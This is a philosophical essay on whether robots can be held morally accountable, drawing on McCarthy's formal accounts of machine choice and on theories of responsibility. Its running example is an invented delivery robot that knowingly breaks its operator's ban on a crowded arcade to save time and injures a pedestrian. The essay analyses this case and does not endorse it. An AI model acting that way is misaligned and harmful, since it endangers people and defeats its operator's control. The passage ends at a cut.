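# Robots' awareness of their own choices, and whether a machine needs feelings or intelligence to be held to account

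## The question and the terms it needs

Robots and other AI systems now choose many of their own actions, and some of those actions hurt people. Philosophers and lawyers mostly ask which human should answer for the harm. A further question is whether the machine itself could ever be held to account, and what it would have to be like for that to be possible. In *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, Müller (2020) defines a robot as a physical machine that senses its surroundings and exerts force on them, for example with a gripper or a turning wheel. Some robots run AI software, and others just follow a fixed script.

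In an invented case, a delivery robot carries parcels across a town centre. Its operator has barred it from a crowded shopping arcade, and the ban is in the robot's map. The permitted route goes round the block. One day the robot goes through the arcade because it is quicker, and knocks down a pedestrian.

Somebody will want to hold the robot to account for this. For that to make sense, the robot would presumably have to know that the arcade was off limits and that people were walking there, and perhaps also that the street was open to it. Would it also have to feel anything, such as dread of a penalty beforehand or remorse once the pedestrian was on the ground?

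John McCarthy, a founder of artificial intelligence, came close to this question in *Free will and determinism* (McCarthy, 1984), an April 1984 letter to his colleague Don Perlis. The letter discussed an anthology of philosophers that Perlis had recommended. McCarthy thought the philosophers dwelt on what a person "could have" done because they wanted to know when praise, blame, reward or punishment fits an action. A robot has more use for "can", since it must work out what it is able to do next before it can choose well, and McCarthy held that one can explain "can" without discussing blame. He added that moral judgement is also separable from reward and punishment. A child might say "It's a bad robot, it kicked my cat" without having an opinion on whether people should punish robots or debug them.

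The child has judged the robot, but what to do with it is still open. It is less clear what kind of judgement the child made. McCarthy calls it moral, but people also call brakes bad and mean only that they work badly. If the child means that, the obvious response is to debug the robot, and punishing it would be silly. If the child means that the robot did wrong, the robot has to be capable of doing wrong, and the fact that it kicked a cat does not settle whether it is.

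### Causing harm and answering for it

The delivery robot caused the pedestrian's fall. We can say this without assuming anything about its mind, since a loose roof tile can also cause an injury. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Moral Responsibility*, causing an outcome is not enough to make a person morally responsible for it. A young child can cause harm without meeting the general requirements for moral responsibility. An adult who flips a switch and sets off an explosion may be blameless if he had no reason to expect it.

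Liability is a duty to bear the cost of a harm, usually by paying. The law can impose it on a party that did nothing wrong, so the company that runs the robot may owe the pedestrian her medical bills even if everyone at the company took proper care. The robot could not pay them because it owns nothing.

An agent is answerable when it makes sense to ask it why it acted and to expect its own reasons in reply. An engineer can also learn from the route log why the robot went through the arcade, but then the answer comes from the engineer. In *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, Shoemaker (2011) argued that a full theory needs three separate conceptions of responsibility. According to a review of his later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, attributability concerns an agent's character, answerability its judgement and accountability its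 regard for others. The delivery robot might be responsible in some of these senses and not others. If it can state the options it compared and the weight it gave the ban, one could criticise its judgement and still find nothing in the robot that amounts to regard or disregard for the pedestrian. "Holding to account" is broader than Shoemaker's "accountability". It means requiring an agent to answer for its act and attaching consequences to the act, and it includes liability as well as blame and punishment.

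Blame is a reproach aimed at an agent for its wrongdoing. The robot is blameworthy if it did wrong in a way that makes the reproach fitting. This is a stronger claim than saying the robot caused what happened. A sanction is any disadvantage that someone imposes on an agent because it broke a rule. For example, if the robot's software counts completed deliveries as its goal, the operator might take it off its busiest routes for a week. Punishment is a sanction that also condemns the agent for a wrong, and an agent is punishable if it makes sense to punish it. Whether it can make sense to punish an agent that cannot suffer is a separate dispute.

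The requirements become progressively stricter, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a reason given by the philosopher Gary Watson. Saying that an act reflects what an agent values describes the agent. Holding the agent accountable also places a demand on it, with the prospect of adverse treatment if it fails to meet that demand, and this raises questions of fairness that the description does not. Noting that the robot caused the fall raises no concern about fairness, but it may be unfair to demand of the robot what it had no means of grasping.

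### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually name two conditions for moral responsibility, each necessary and together sufficient, according to *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, 2018). The control condition requires that the agent had enough freedom or control in acting. The knowledge condition, also called the epistemic condition, requires that the agent was suitably aware of what it was doing.

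One traditional reading of control is that the agent could have done otherwise. A robot with fixed software seems to fail this condition, since the same map, parcels and traffic would send it down the arcade every time. But if determinism is true, people fail it too, and many philosophers have concluded that responsibility must rest on something else. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells the best-known argument, which Harry Frankfurt published in 1969. Jones is considering an action, and Black stands ready to make him perform it if he wavers. Jones does it unprompted, so Black never interferes. Jones could not have avoided the action, yet he seems responsible. In a robot version, a prankster holds a remote control that would steer the robot into the arcade at the first sign that it was about to pick the street, but the robot enters the arcade through its own planning and the prankster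 never presses the button. Critics of Frankfurt doubt that such cases remove every alternative, but the cases do draw attention to how the act came about.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza built the most influential account of control on that idea. An agent has what they call guidance control when the process that produces the act is the agent's own and is responsive to reasons. Responsiveness to reasons is the ability to recognise considerations for and against an act and to act differently when they differ. A person under hypnosis lacks it, because he would do the same thing whatever reasons there were. Engineers can test a robot for at least part of this ability. They can put a fire or a school party in the arcade, or make the shortcut longer than the street, and see whether the planner changes its route. The planner's responsiveness would be irrelevant if a wheel jammed and the robot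 rolled into the arcade, because the planner would not have produced that movement.

But Fischer and Ravizza ask for more than that. The agent must show an understandable pattern in the reasons it takes up, and some of those reasons must be moral. A planner that reacts to minutes and battery charge but to nothing about people fails this test, even if it plans well. Fischer and Ravizza also require that the process be the agent's own. This is awkward for a machine because they define ownership by the agent's history, and a company built the robot's planner.

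For the knowledge condition, the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the case of John, who presses a wall button and starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing. She falls and breaks an arm. If John took the button for a light switch, he did not know what he was doing, and that seems to excuse him unless his ignorance was itself his fault. Four kinds of awareness are candidates for what blame requires, and each has a counterpart in the arcade:

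- Awareness of the action, under a fitting description. "Moving to the next waypoint" would not do if the robot had no representation of entering a barred and crowded place.
- Awareness of the action's moral significance. On one view the agent must believe that the act is wrong. On a rival view it is enough to be aware of what makes it wrong, here that somebody could get hurt.
- Awareness of consequences. Philosophers disagree on whether the agent must foresee the very kind of harm that occurs, a broken arm for example, or only that someone might come to harm.
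- Awareness of alternatives, in this case that the robot could have gone round the block.

Some philosophers reject particular items on this list, and some deny that responsibility needs awareness at all. "Knowledge" is also probably too strong a word. In an example by Gideon Rosen, Dorfman poisons his wife with arsenic he bought from a chemist notorious for selling sugar as arsenic. Dorfman's belief that he has arsenic is true but poorly justified, so he does not know it, yet he seems just as blameworthy as if he did. By the same reasoning, a robot that registered the ban from an unreliable data feed and went in anyway would not be excused by the feed's unreliability.

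### The responsibility gap

*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) applies the two conditions to the humans around a machine. It describes an old arrangement in which responsibility depends on the operating manual. While a machine behaves as the manual specifies, the operator can predict its actions and therefore answers for them. When it departs from the manual, the manufacturer answers for its actions. Machines that keep learning in use disrupt this arrangement because the rules they act on change after they leave the factory.

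One of Matthias's examples is based on AIBO, a robot dog that Sony sold as a toy. He imagines an advanced version that adjusts its own gait, learns that galloping saves battery power, and runs into a small child. The manufacturer did not program the gallop, and the parents only switched on a toy. Matthias uses "responsibility gap" to mean a class of machine actions that nobody controls enough to assume responsibility for, so the usual ways of assigning responsibility would be unjust.

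Whether the delivery robot falls into such a gap depends on why it went through the arcade. If its programmers entered the ban as a small penalty that a few saved minutes could outweigh, they made an ordinary, foreseeable mistake. If the robot learned over thousands of trips to discount such bans, and no engineer could have discovered this by inspecting its software, Matthias's argument is plausible. Even then, the company could foresee that a learning machine among pedestrians would make some errors. Matthias answers that a statistical expectation is no guarantee against error and so does not help to assign responsibility. That answer is more convincing for blame than for liability, which companies insure against using such statistics. Matthias mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together.

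Müller raises a different doubt in a discussion of autonomous weapons, arguing that people do not assume somebody is responsible for every event and that the real issue may be how to distribute the risk. Matthias himself describes a technician on Earth who steers a Mars vehicle through a sandstorm, with signals taking twenty minutes to arrive, and loses it in a hole. In this case, nobody is responsible and society absorbs the loss. Matthias therefore needs a reason to treat the galloping dog differently. The best one he offers is that such machines are spreading and people are unlikely to give them up.

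Matthias sets aside whether machines are really intelligent because, he says, the gap concerns the human side of the relationship. If no human can rightly take the blame for the arcade, it does not follow that the robot can, since the robot would have to meet the conditions itself.

### Consciousness, feeling and intelligence

"Awareness" in the knowledge condition may mean either of two things, which the philosopher Ned Block named phenomenal consciousness and access consciousness. Phenomenal consciousness is experience, and a state has it if there is something it is like to be in that state. Access consciousness is the availability of information to an agent's reasoning, memory, report and control of action. Stoljar's *In Praise of Poise* quotes the definition from the published version of Block's article, which requires the content to be poised for use as a premise in reasoning, for the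 rational control of action and for the rational control of speech. Memory matters here because a robot that has to answer for an act later must still have the information.

Block (1994), in *On a Confusion about a Function of Consciousness*, drew on cases of blindsight. Some patients with damage to the primary visual cortex say they see nothing in part of their visual field, yet they guess reliably when an experimenter asks whether a line there is vertical or horizontal. The information is in the brain and affects the answer, but the patients cannot use it in their own reasoning. Similarly, the delivery robot's bumper might detect a pedestrian's leg and trip the brakes while the planner and the speech software received nothing. The robot would then have reacted to the pedestrian without being access-conscious of her.

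Writers on blindsight had inferred that experience is what lets people reason with what they see. Block objected that the patients lack both access and experience, so their cases cannot show what experience contributes by itself. Likewise, if the robot can report that it compared two routes and chose the barred one, that is evidence of access but leaves open whether it experiences anything. Block also thought that too little was known to judge whether a system without experience could process information just as people do. He compared experience to the water in a hydraulic computer, which is part of how that computer works even if an electrical computer could do the same job without water.

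A feeling is a phenomenally conscious state that is pleasant or unpleasant, such as pain, fear or guilt. A functional emotion is an internal state that guides behaviour as an emotion does, whether or not it is felt. If a signal in the delivery robot rose after each collision and made the robot slow down and avoid crowds, that signal would guide its behaviour in some of the ways fear does.

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Anthropic looked for such states in the company's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. They had the model write short stories about characters with one of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories and subtracted the average across all emotions, which left a characteristic pattern. They then strengthened some of these patterns while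 the model was choosing between activities. Strengthening the "blissful" pattern on the description of an activity raised the model's preference for it by an average of 212 points on the Elo scale, which is used to rank chess players, and strengthening "hostile" lowered it by 303. So the patterns affect what the model chooses. The researchers state that none of this implies subjective experience. They also found no evidence of an emotional state that persists in the model's activity, though the model might track one by other means. This matters for anything like guilt, which has to continue after the act.

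Intelligence is the ability to model situations, foresee consequences and find means to ends. Müller uses a looser definition, complex behaviour that helps to reach goals, and by that standard the delivery robot showed intelligence when it found the quicker way. But it may have treated the ban as one more number in its calculation. Finding a quicker route is different from responding to reasons, at least the kind the pedestrian would care about.

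### Three questions that people run together

Holding a robot to account raises the questions of what it must know, what it must feel, and what would change its behaviour. People often answer one of these questions and assume the others are settled.

Discussions of what a person is tend to link knowing and feeling. Müller notes that philosophers normally take every moral agent, a being with responsibilities, to be also a moral patient, a being to whom harm matters. Not every moral patient is an agent, since a simple animal can feel pain without being able to make a justified choice. A robot that understood its options but felt nothing would be an agent without being a patient, which the usual view of persons does not allow for. Such a robot may not really be an agent, or the usual view may be based on humans and apply only to them.

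Some philosophers have deliberately merged responsibility with the third question. In 1930, Moritz Schlick held that the one responsible for an act is whoever must be punished or rewarded for the punishment or reward to work. On that view, the delivery robot is responsible if penalties would keep it out of the arcade next time, and nothing else about its mind matters. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, R. Jay Wallace objected that blame is directed at the wrongdoer for a past act, while a policy of producing good results applies to anyone the response might influence. In exceptional cases, such a policy could even recommend treating an innocent person as guilty.

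Behaviour can also change without anyone being responsible. The operator could constrain the robot by putting a gate across the arcade, which prevents the act whatever the robot expects. Or the operator could correct the robot by retraining its planner, which is the "debugging" of McCarthy's letter. Deterrence requires more of the robot, because it works by making the agent expect a sanction. The robot must be able to connect the shortcut with the later sanction, and its goals must give it a reason to avoid that sanction. Whether the sanction must also hurt is a separate question, and the answer may be different for deterrence than for blame.

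## Having choices and knowing that one has them

Saying that a delivery robot could have gone round the block may mean only that the street was open and the right commands to its wheels would have taken it that way. It may also mean that the robot had worked out that it could go that way. McCarthy (2000) separated these two claims in a paper on the kind of free will that robots need. An agent has a choice when different outputs from it would lead to different results. It is aware of the choice when it represents its options as options, in a form it can use in reasoning, whether or not this feels like anything.

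He aimed to build more useful robots, and he declined to console readers who find determinism distressing. As a compatibilist, he thought an agent can be free even if earlier causes determine everything it does. He also thought free will comes in degrees, with none in a car, a little in a chess program, and a lot in a human being.

### What an agent can do

McCarthy writes Poss(P, s) for the set of results that an agent P can achieve in a situation s:

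Poss(P, s) = {x | Can(P, x, s)}

In the interesting cases, x is a state of affairs, such as having a new house, rather than a single movement. For the delivery robot on the day of the accident, the set includes having delivered the parcel through the arcade and having delivered it along the street.

McCarthy defines "can" by treating the world as a system of automata. An automaton is a simple machine that receives and sends signals, and whose next state is fully determined by its present state and the signals it receives. To find out what one automaton p can do, we replace its outputs to the rest of the system with inputs whose values we can set freely. p can bring about a condition if some sequence of those values would eventually bring it about. The test does not depend on how p's internal workings determine the signals it actually sends.

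His worked example has three automata, and each starts in state 0. Automaton 2 follows this rule, where a2 is its state, s1 is the signal from automaton 1, s3 is the signal from automaton 3 and t is the time:

a2(t + 1) = a2(t) + s1(t) + 2s3(t)

Signals are never negative, so automaton 2's state can only stay the same or increase. Automaton 1 sends 2 while its state is 0, which lasts one step, and sends 1 afterwards. Automaton 3 sends 0 while its state is 0, and it never leaves that state.

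Automaton 2 therefore goes from 0 to 0 + 2 + 0 = 2 at the first step. It continues to 3, 4 and so on, and is never in state 1. If we cut the output line of automaton 1 and feed in a 1 at the start instead, automaton 2 goes to 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. So automaton 1 can put automaton 2 in state 1, but it won't.

Next, reconnect automaton 1 and cut the line from automaton 3. Automaton 1 again sends its 2, so automaton 2 reaches at least 2 whatever we feed in, and it can't come back down. Automaton 3 cannot put automaton 2 in state 1. (McCarthy's own comment says that automaton 1 sends it to state 1 here, which must be a slip, since his equations give 2.)

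| Time | State of automaton 2 as things are | If automaton 1 had first sent 1 | If automaton 3 had first sent 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 6 |

The last column shows that automaton 3 has choices too. It could have made automaton 2 skip states 2 and 3, but it has no way of getting automaton 2 into state 1.

Although the system is completely deterministic, automaton 1 can do something it will not do, because "can" here depends on an agent's position in the world and not on what is inside it. A machine with different workings, attached to the same lines, could do exactly the same things. McCarthy thought this sense of "can" was roughly the right one for a robot to use when deciding what to do. A program that decides by reasoning has not yet computed what it will do, so while deciding it should treat as possible anything that some sequence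 of its outputs would achieve.

### Where to cut the lines

Whether we say a person can do something depends on where we separate him from the world. If we make the cut at the joints, McCarthy notes, we have to say that he can jump over a building, because some sequence of joint movements would take him over it. If we cut at the nerves that lead to the muscles, the weakness of his muscles counts and he cannot jump that high, but he can ride a unicycle even if he has never learned. McCarthy also imagines an "organ of will" that sends decisions to the part of the brain that holds knowledge. If we cut there, the person cannot dial the President's secret telephone number, because he doesn't know it.

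People use several of these notions and sometimes mix two in one sentence, so McCarthy did not look for a single correct cut. But the choice matters a great deal for blame. Suppose the delivery robot's sensors missed the pedestrian. If we cut at the wheels, the robot could have avoided her, because the right commands would have stopped it in time. If we cut where the planner passes on its decisions, the robot could not have avoided her, because a decision to spare her would not have given the rest of the machine her location. It would be odd to blame the robot based on the cut at the wheels.

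Signals from outside raise a related problem. Suppose roadworks may close either of two streets. No fixed series of turns gets the parcel through in both cases, but a robot that looks first and then chooses its turns will always get through. McCarthy defines one sense of "can" in which the robot can't deliver the parcel, because the same outputs have to work whatever happens outside, while in another sense it can, because its outputs may depend on what it perceives. The second sense seems better suited to blame. But it counts a result as achievable if some automaton in the same place would achieve it, so a poor robot may count as able to do what only a better one could have done.

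We also have to decide what counts as one agent. McCarthy imagines two Martians watching a meeting. One sees a group of people, and the other sees one thing made of all the heads and another made of all the bodies. The first Martian can point out that a head interacts more closely with its own body than with other heads, and continues to do so after the meeting ends. McCarthy also argues that few systems divide into parts that interact only weakly, so a system that divides well in one way will hardly ever divide equally well in another. These arguments are convincing for people but less so for a fleet of delivery robots that share one planner on the operator's server, because the second Martian's way of dividing things might fit the fleet.

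### "I can, but I won't"

Automaton 1 has a choice but is not aware of it. To be aware of the choice, an agent must hold facts about its own possibilities in a form it can reason with. McCarthy represents these facts in the situation calculus, a logical language for describing actions. Result(a, s) is the situation that follows if the agent performs action a in situation s. Three axioms are enough for his smallest example.

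- If an action is possible, the agent can reach the situation it leads to: Possible(a, s) → Can(Result(a, s), s).
- If the agent can reach that situation, and every other situation it can reach is less good, it should perform the action: Can(Result(a, s), s) ∧ (∀s′)(Can(s′, s) → s′ <good Result(a, s)) → Should(a, s). The formula needs the word "other" from McCarthy's explanation, or it would require the best situation to be worse than itself.
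- If the agent can reach one situation, it will not perform an action that leads to a worse one: Can(Result(a, s), s) ∧ Result(a′, s) <good Result(a, s) → ¬WillDo(a′, s).

Let a be the trip through the arcade and a′ the trip by the street. Both are possible, so the robot infers that it can reach either result. If it ranks results by travel time, it also infers that it should take the arcade and will not take the street. It now holds the sentences "I can go by the street" and "I will not go by the street". The axioms don't specify what makes one situation better than another, and a ranking that gave the ban enough weight would reverse the conclusion.

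McCarthy credits the phrase "I can, but I won't" to Sarah McCarthy, aged four. The philosopher Patrick Suppes had argued that complexity is central to free action, and McCarthy offered his few lines of logic as a counterexample.

Sentences like these give the robot awareness only if the rest of the system can use them. *Awareness and Understanding in Computer Programs* (McCarthy, 1995), a review of a book by the physicist Roger Penrose, describes a robot's consciousness as a part of its memory that a sentence has to enter before the robot can reason with it. This is close to access consciousness and does not cover experience.

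### Simple deterministic free will

Two years after the paper with the automata, McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, began to reduce free will to a mechanism with two stages. The first stage lists the possible actions and works out the consequences of each. The second stage picks the action whose consequences the agent prefers, and the agent performs it. With two actions, the rule for choosing is:

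Choose(actor, a1, a2, s) = if Prefers(actor, Result(a1, s), Result(a2, s)) then a1 else a2

A further axiom states that the chosen action is the one that occurs. In McCarthy's example, a man called greedy John can perform one action that leaves him with two million dollars or another that leaves him with one million. He always prefers more wealth, so he performs the first. Without this preference, a list of what would follow from each action does not determine his choice. McCarthy thought people feel they have free will because they can observe the stage at which they have identified their options but not yet chosen.

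The consequences in this scheme are the agent's own predictions, which McCarthy made clear are only approximate descriptions of situations. The robot in the arcade may have compared "parcel delivered in six minutes" with "parcel delivered in nine minutes" without either description mentioning people. It would then have chosen freely in McCarthy's sense, but between two options that left out the fact anyone would blame it for.

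An agent that reacts directly to its situation has no free will in this sense. McCarthy's example is the blink reflex, which protects an animal's eyes without the animal comparing outcomes. An animal that weighed the danger to its eyes before going through some bushes would be exercising free will. He doubted that many animals do this, and he thought people often don't either, because practice replaces comparison with automatic reaction.

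### Two programs that make the same moves

A program that plays noughts and crosses usually considers the moves open to it. But the game has so few positions that a programmer could store a move for each one in a table for the program to look up. With the right entries, this program would make the same moves as one that considers its options. McCarthy held that only the program that considers its options has simple deterministic free will. He mentioned chess programs by Ken Thompson that used such tables for endings with five or fewer pieces.

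He concluded that free will depends on a system's structure and not just on its behaviour. This follows because he defined exercising free will as comparing consequences, and the table program compares nothing when it moves. A person or another program did the comparing when the table was made. If a delivery robot worked from a table of routes, anyone who wanted to know why it took the arcade would have to ask how the arcade got into the table.

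Both programs have the same choices, however. The test of cutting the output lines does not depend on what is inside a machine, so Poss(P, s) is the same set for both. They differ in that only one of them works through its options.

The two programs behave alike only while the game stays the same. If a new rule forbids the centre square, the searching program can leave it out of its list of moves, whereas somebody has to rewrite the table. One might otherwise object that nobody can observe the difference between the programs, so it should not matter to how we treat a machine. A large enough table could cover the new rule as well, so behaviour never quite proves which structure a program has, but it can make one much more likely than another.

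McCarthy proposed an experiment of this kind for apes. An ape moves a lever left or right, which pushes a prize off a shelf. The prize bounces off six baffles, whose 64 possible settings determine whether it reaches the ape or a rival. If the ape trains on 32 of the settings and then succeeds on the other 32 without further trial and error, it is reasonable to conclude that the ape predicts where the prize will go. With a single baffle, the ape could succeed just by learning a rule.

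McCarthy conjectured that any successful program for the full game of chess must compare alternatives, because a complete table of moves would be too big. He did not discuss neural networks that turn a camera image directly into a steering command. Such a network stores no table, but it may never list its options either. To apply his criterion to it, engineers would have to find out whether anything inside the network represents the alternatives and their results.

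### What an agent gains by knowing its choices

Chess programs generate moves and score them, but McCarthy thought they know very little about their possibilities as a set. A human player can notice that a position is cramped, with few moves that are not disastrous, and can try to cramp the opponent. McCarthy suspected that a program would need to think about its choices this way to play as well as IBM's Deep Blue with a millionth of the computation. A robot that knows it has too few options can also arrange to have more next time.

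He gives everyday examples of such reasoning. A student can put off a decision because she knows she could apply to any university next year. A traveller can learn from thinking that he could have booked a cheap fare yesterday. An agent can ask whether its last decision was wrong and whether it can still reverse it. The delivery robot would need this ability to turn back halfway down the arcade.

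McCarthy later proposed a way to compare situations by the freedom they offer. Situation s1 is at least as free as s2 if every condition that a single action could bring about from s2 can also be achieved from s1. A person who drives to work instead of cycling has more freedom in this sense, because she can shop on the way home. Agents sometimes want fewer choices, and so burn their bridges or promise to love until death, perhaps because they don't trust their future preferences or because the commitment brings a benefit now. McCarthy said he could not yet formalise such cases. These cases are relevant to bans, because a robot that understood its own weakness for short cuts might ask the operator to lock the arcade gate.

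An agent that has to answer for an act later needs a record of the options it rejected. *Todd Moody's Zombies* (McCarthy, 1997), a reply to an article about imaginary beings that behave like people but lack consciousness, lists what a robot should be able to observe in itself. The robot should keep a journal of physical and intellectual events, be able to explain why it believes something, and be able to observe its goals. A program may work through a stack of subgoals without being able to form sentences about them, so McCarthy says the stack must be "observable and not merely obeyable". A delivery robot that obeyed its cost function but couldn't inspect it could report that it chose the arcade, but not why it gave the ban so little weight.

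McCarthy expected machines to surpass people here. He observed in *Notes on Self-Awareness* (2004) that a programmer can let a program read every part of its own memory, whereas people cannot observe the basic states of their brains. A machine could also know the limits of its awareness. In one of his examples, it knows that its battery may run low without its noticing, perhaps because a sensor is broken. His slides *What Will Self-Aware Computer Systems Be?* (2004) list the actions a system is free to choose among as one of the things it should be aware of.

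He was less consistent about whether such awareness is part of free will. In the 1997 reply he claimed that the ability to understand one's own choices is free will. In *Simple Deterministic Free Will* he says that comparing consequences is enough, and that chess programs have free will without being conscious of it. The later usage is probably better here, because a machine that compares its options may be unable to report that it did so.

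### No human emotions, and no theory of blame

None of this machinery includes feelings, and McCarthy stated that "a human emotional structure is not required for robots". He gave his reasons in *Making Robots Conscious of their Mental States* (1995), in a section that the blog post *Giving Artificial Intelligence the (Freudian) Slip* (2011) reprints. Aaron Sloman and Monica Croucher had argued in 1981 that sufficiently intelligent robots would automatically have emotions somewhat like ours. McCarthy replied that giving robots such emotions would take a special effort.

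McCarthy based his argument on a theory that people reason mainly with the ideas in their consciousness at the time, and that emotions influence which ideas get in. Anger, for example, brings up thoughts of its target and of ways to attack it. The body does this with chemicals, a mechanism people inherit from their animal ancestors. An engineer could imitate panic in a robot by storing a number for its level of fear and letting that number control which sentences enter its short-term memory. But a robot could be intelligent without this mechanism, and McCarthy thought engineers should leave it out, because a robot can weigh the need to react to danger together with its other goals.

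He also warned that visibly sad or angry robots would lead people, starting with children, to treat them as persons. Yet he was willing to give robots states we could call hopes, because such states last and a robot can observe them. He left open whether robot fears should be the opposite of hopes. He did not claim that a robot would feel these functional emotions.

McCarthy's argument shows at most that intelligence does not require emotions like ours. He was thinking of programs written by hand, but machines that learn may acquire such states without any special effort. Sofroniew and colleagues found emotion patterns in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that influence its choices, although nobody programmed them in the way McCarthy imagined programming panic. His theory also describes only how emotions select ideas, not whether an agent needs emotions to understand why knocking down a pedestrian is wrong.

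McCarthy did not claim to have explained blame. He set the subject aside in 2000, and in *Simple Deterministic Free Will* he wrote that praise and blame require more structure, such as a distinction between good and bad actions or outcomes. Greedy John lacks this distinction and has only a preference for money. McCarthy added that blaming people means allowing for human peculiarities, such as schizophrenia, that nobody would have a reason to program into a robot. However, he noted that an old legal test for insanity uses essentially his criteria for free will. He wrote of machines, "I don't know if all praise or blame for robots is artificial", and thought one might praise a robot to get it to do more of the same.

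### When it makes sense to call a machine a chooser

McCarthy counts a simple chess program as having free will. The philosopher Christian List does not, although he agrees that AI systems could have it. *Can AI systems have free will?* (List, 2024) sets three conditions. The system must be an intentional agent, which acts towards goals on the basis of states such as beliefs and desires. It must have more than one course of action to choose from. And its beliefs and desires must control what it does. We find out whether a system meets these conditions by asking whether viewing it as such an agent best explains its behaviour.

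List handles determinism differently from McCarthy. A computer's exact physical state may allow only one next step, but many different physical states fit the same description of its beliefs and goals, and some of these states might lead to one action and some to another. More than one action can therefore be possible at the level of beliefs and goals, which is the level at which we explain choices. A choice may still be predictable. List's friends know that he dislikes alcoholic drinks and can predict what he will order, but he still chooses it.

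His condition of control depends on what would have happened in other circumstances. The delivery robot's goal of saving time controlled its trip if the robot would not have entered the arcade without that goal, and would still have entered with it in similar circumstances.

A simple chess program fails List's test because we can explain it just as well without mentioning choice, as a device that takes each position to exactly one next position. A thermostat also fails, even though we could describe it as believing that the room is cold. We have no workable explanation that leaves out choice for people, and perhaps none for very complex AI systems.

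This is less convincing for a strong chess program than for a thermostat. We can say that some rule takes each position to the next, but in practice nobody can state the rule without describing the search for good moves. List concedes in a footnote that if the rule has to mention the program's objective, we may not have eliminated choice. McCarthy's automata paper mentions superhuman Martians who could predict a chess program from its electronics, while a human player can only say that it will avoid certain disastrous moves. If free will depended on the best explanation available to the observer, the program would have it for the human player but not for the Martians, and a delivery robot could lose it when its engineers learned to read its software.

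List can partly avoid this result. He suggests that a good explanation in terms of agency may be evidence of a real capacity without being the capacity itself, much as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. This leaves open what the capacity is, and McCarthy's two stages are one possible answer. List has also relaxed his test from an earlier draft, where viewing the system as an agent had to be indispensable, to a later version that requires only good explanatory reasons for viewing it that way.

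The philosopher Sven Nyholm objects that such machines do not act on their own, since people start and supervise them. The delivery robot, for instance, sets out only when somebody gives it parcels. List answers that a system can have free will while it is choosing and be dormant the rest of the time, like a hibernating animal. This seems right for the arcade, because nobody told the robot to take the short cut.

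According to List, free will does not require consciousness, but moral responsibility requires both free will and a capacity for moral thinking.

### Goals that somebody else installed

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility* (2016), Raul Hakli and Pekka Mäkelä raise a difficulty that would remain even if a robot had everything that McCarthy and List ask for. Most arguments against robot responsibility name a missing capacity, and roboticists can reply that they will add it to the next model. Hakli and Mäkelä instead suppose that engineers could build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect critically on their values, and they object to the way the robots would get these capacities.

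Hakli and Mäkelä rely on an example by the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day, seven days a week, and loves it. Her colleague Beth has thought carefully about her life and values many other things more. Their dean hires brainwashers, who secretly remove Beth's values and give her Ann's. Beth now works like Ann, enjoys it, and approves of it when she reflects. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, although their minds are alike in every relevant respect. If so, autonomy depends partly on an agent's history. Hakli and Mäkelä argue that programming a robot is closer to what happened to Beth than to the way people normally acquire their values.

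Unlike Beth, whose own values the brainwashers removed, a new robot has no earlier values to lose. Mele's account also covers this case. If a devil created an agent with values it could not get rid of, those values would still be compelled. Hakli and Mäkelä think every robot is like this agent. A robot may learn a great deal that its makers did not foresee, but it needs an initial objective to learn or do anything. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, this objective is a reward function, a rule that scores its results. The robot did not choose the rule and apparently cannot drop it. Hakli and Mäkelä repeated the argument from history in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019).

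The obvious reply is that people do not choose their first goals either. Genes and upbringing give a child its desires before it can assess them, and later choices build on those desires. A textbook chapter called *No Freedom* argues that nobody ever acts freely, partly because everything we do results from desires we do not control. List avoids that conclusion by pointing out that judges do not ask whether a defendant controlled the whole process that formed his character, a standard under which they could hardly convict anyone.

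Hakli and Mäkelä anticipate the reply. They accept that outside causes may shape people completely, but say the kind of cause matters. As an example, they describe a soldier's son who takes over his father's values and becomes a mercenary. After a couple of years of killing, he grows uneasy, gives up nearly everything he believed in and becomes a peace activist. They doubt that we can even imagine a robot changing in this way.

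But they also say that the source of a compelled value need not be an agent. This weakens their answer, because evolution then counts as a source too, and most people cannot rid themselves of hunger or the fear of pain. The mercenary stands out because he could revise so much of what he had been given, but even he did not choose his initial unease at killing. A robot with a very general first goal might likewise discard many narrower goals it had picked up, and the difference between it and the mercenary would be one of degree.

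A reward function is also probably not always one of the robot's goals. It may be only the rule engineers used to train the robot, and after training the robot acts on whatever dispositions the training produced. Some of those dispositions may be open to revision.

The reply therefore defeats the simple argument that a robot cannot own its choices because someone else supplied its goals. It does not show that a robot owns its choices if it cannot revise any of those goals. McCarthy would have deliberately built robots closer to that kind. He warned against letting subgoals become independent of the larger goals they serve, giving the example of the ideas of good and bad that children learn to please their parents. Yet subgoals becoming independent in this way may be one way people come to hold moral values as their own.

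The reply also doesn't deal with cases that really are like Beth's. If somebody secretly replaced a person's values overnight, she would have a strong excuse for what she did the next morning, whatever we think about genes and upbringing. Robots are far more exposed to this than people, because an operator can change their priorities with a software update. If the operator had lowered the weight of the ban the night before the accident, the trip through the arcade would be much more the operator's choice than the robot's, even if the robot had listed both routes and knew it could take either.

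## Which kinds of awareness accountability requires

A robot that lists its routes and picks one is aware of its options, but people are usually aware of more than that when they choose. At least six things can come into it:

- the options
- the fact that the options are one's own, so that whatever one settles on is what one will do
- the consequences of each option
- the fact that one of them is forbidden or wrong
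- the reason one is acting on
- the feeling of choosing

Suppose the delivery robot had all six kinds of awareness when it entered the arcade. It had worked out both routes and knew it was the one that would travel. It expected that it might knock somebody down, it knew about the ban, and it knew it was going that way to save three minutes. It also had a sense of making up its mind. If people can ever fairly blame a robot, they can blame this one. We can now remove the six one at a time and see whether the verdict changes.

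### Removing them one at a time

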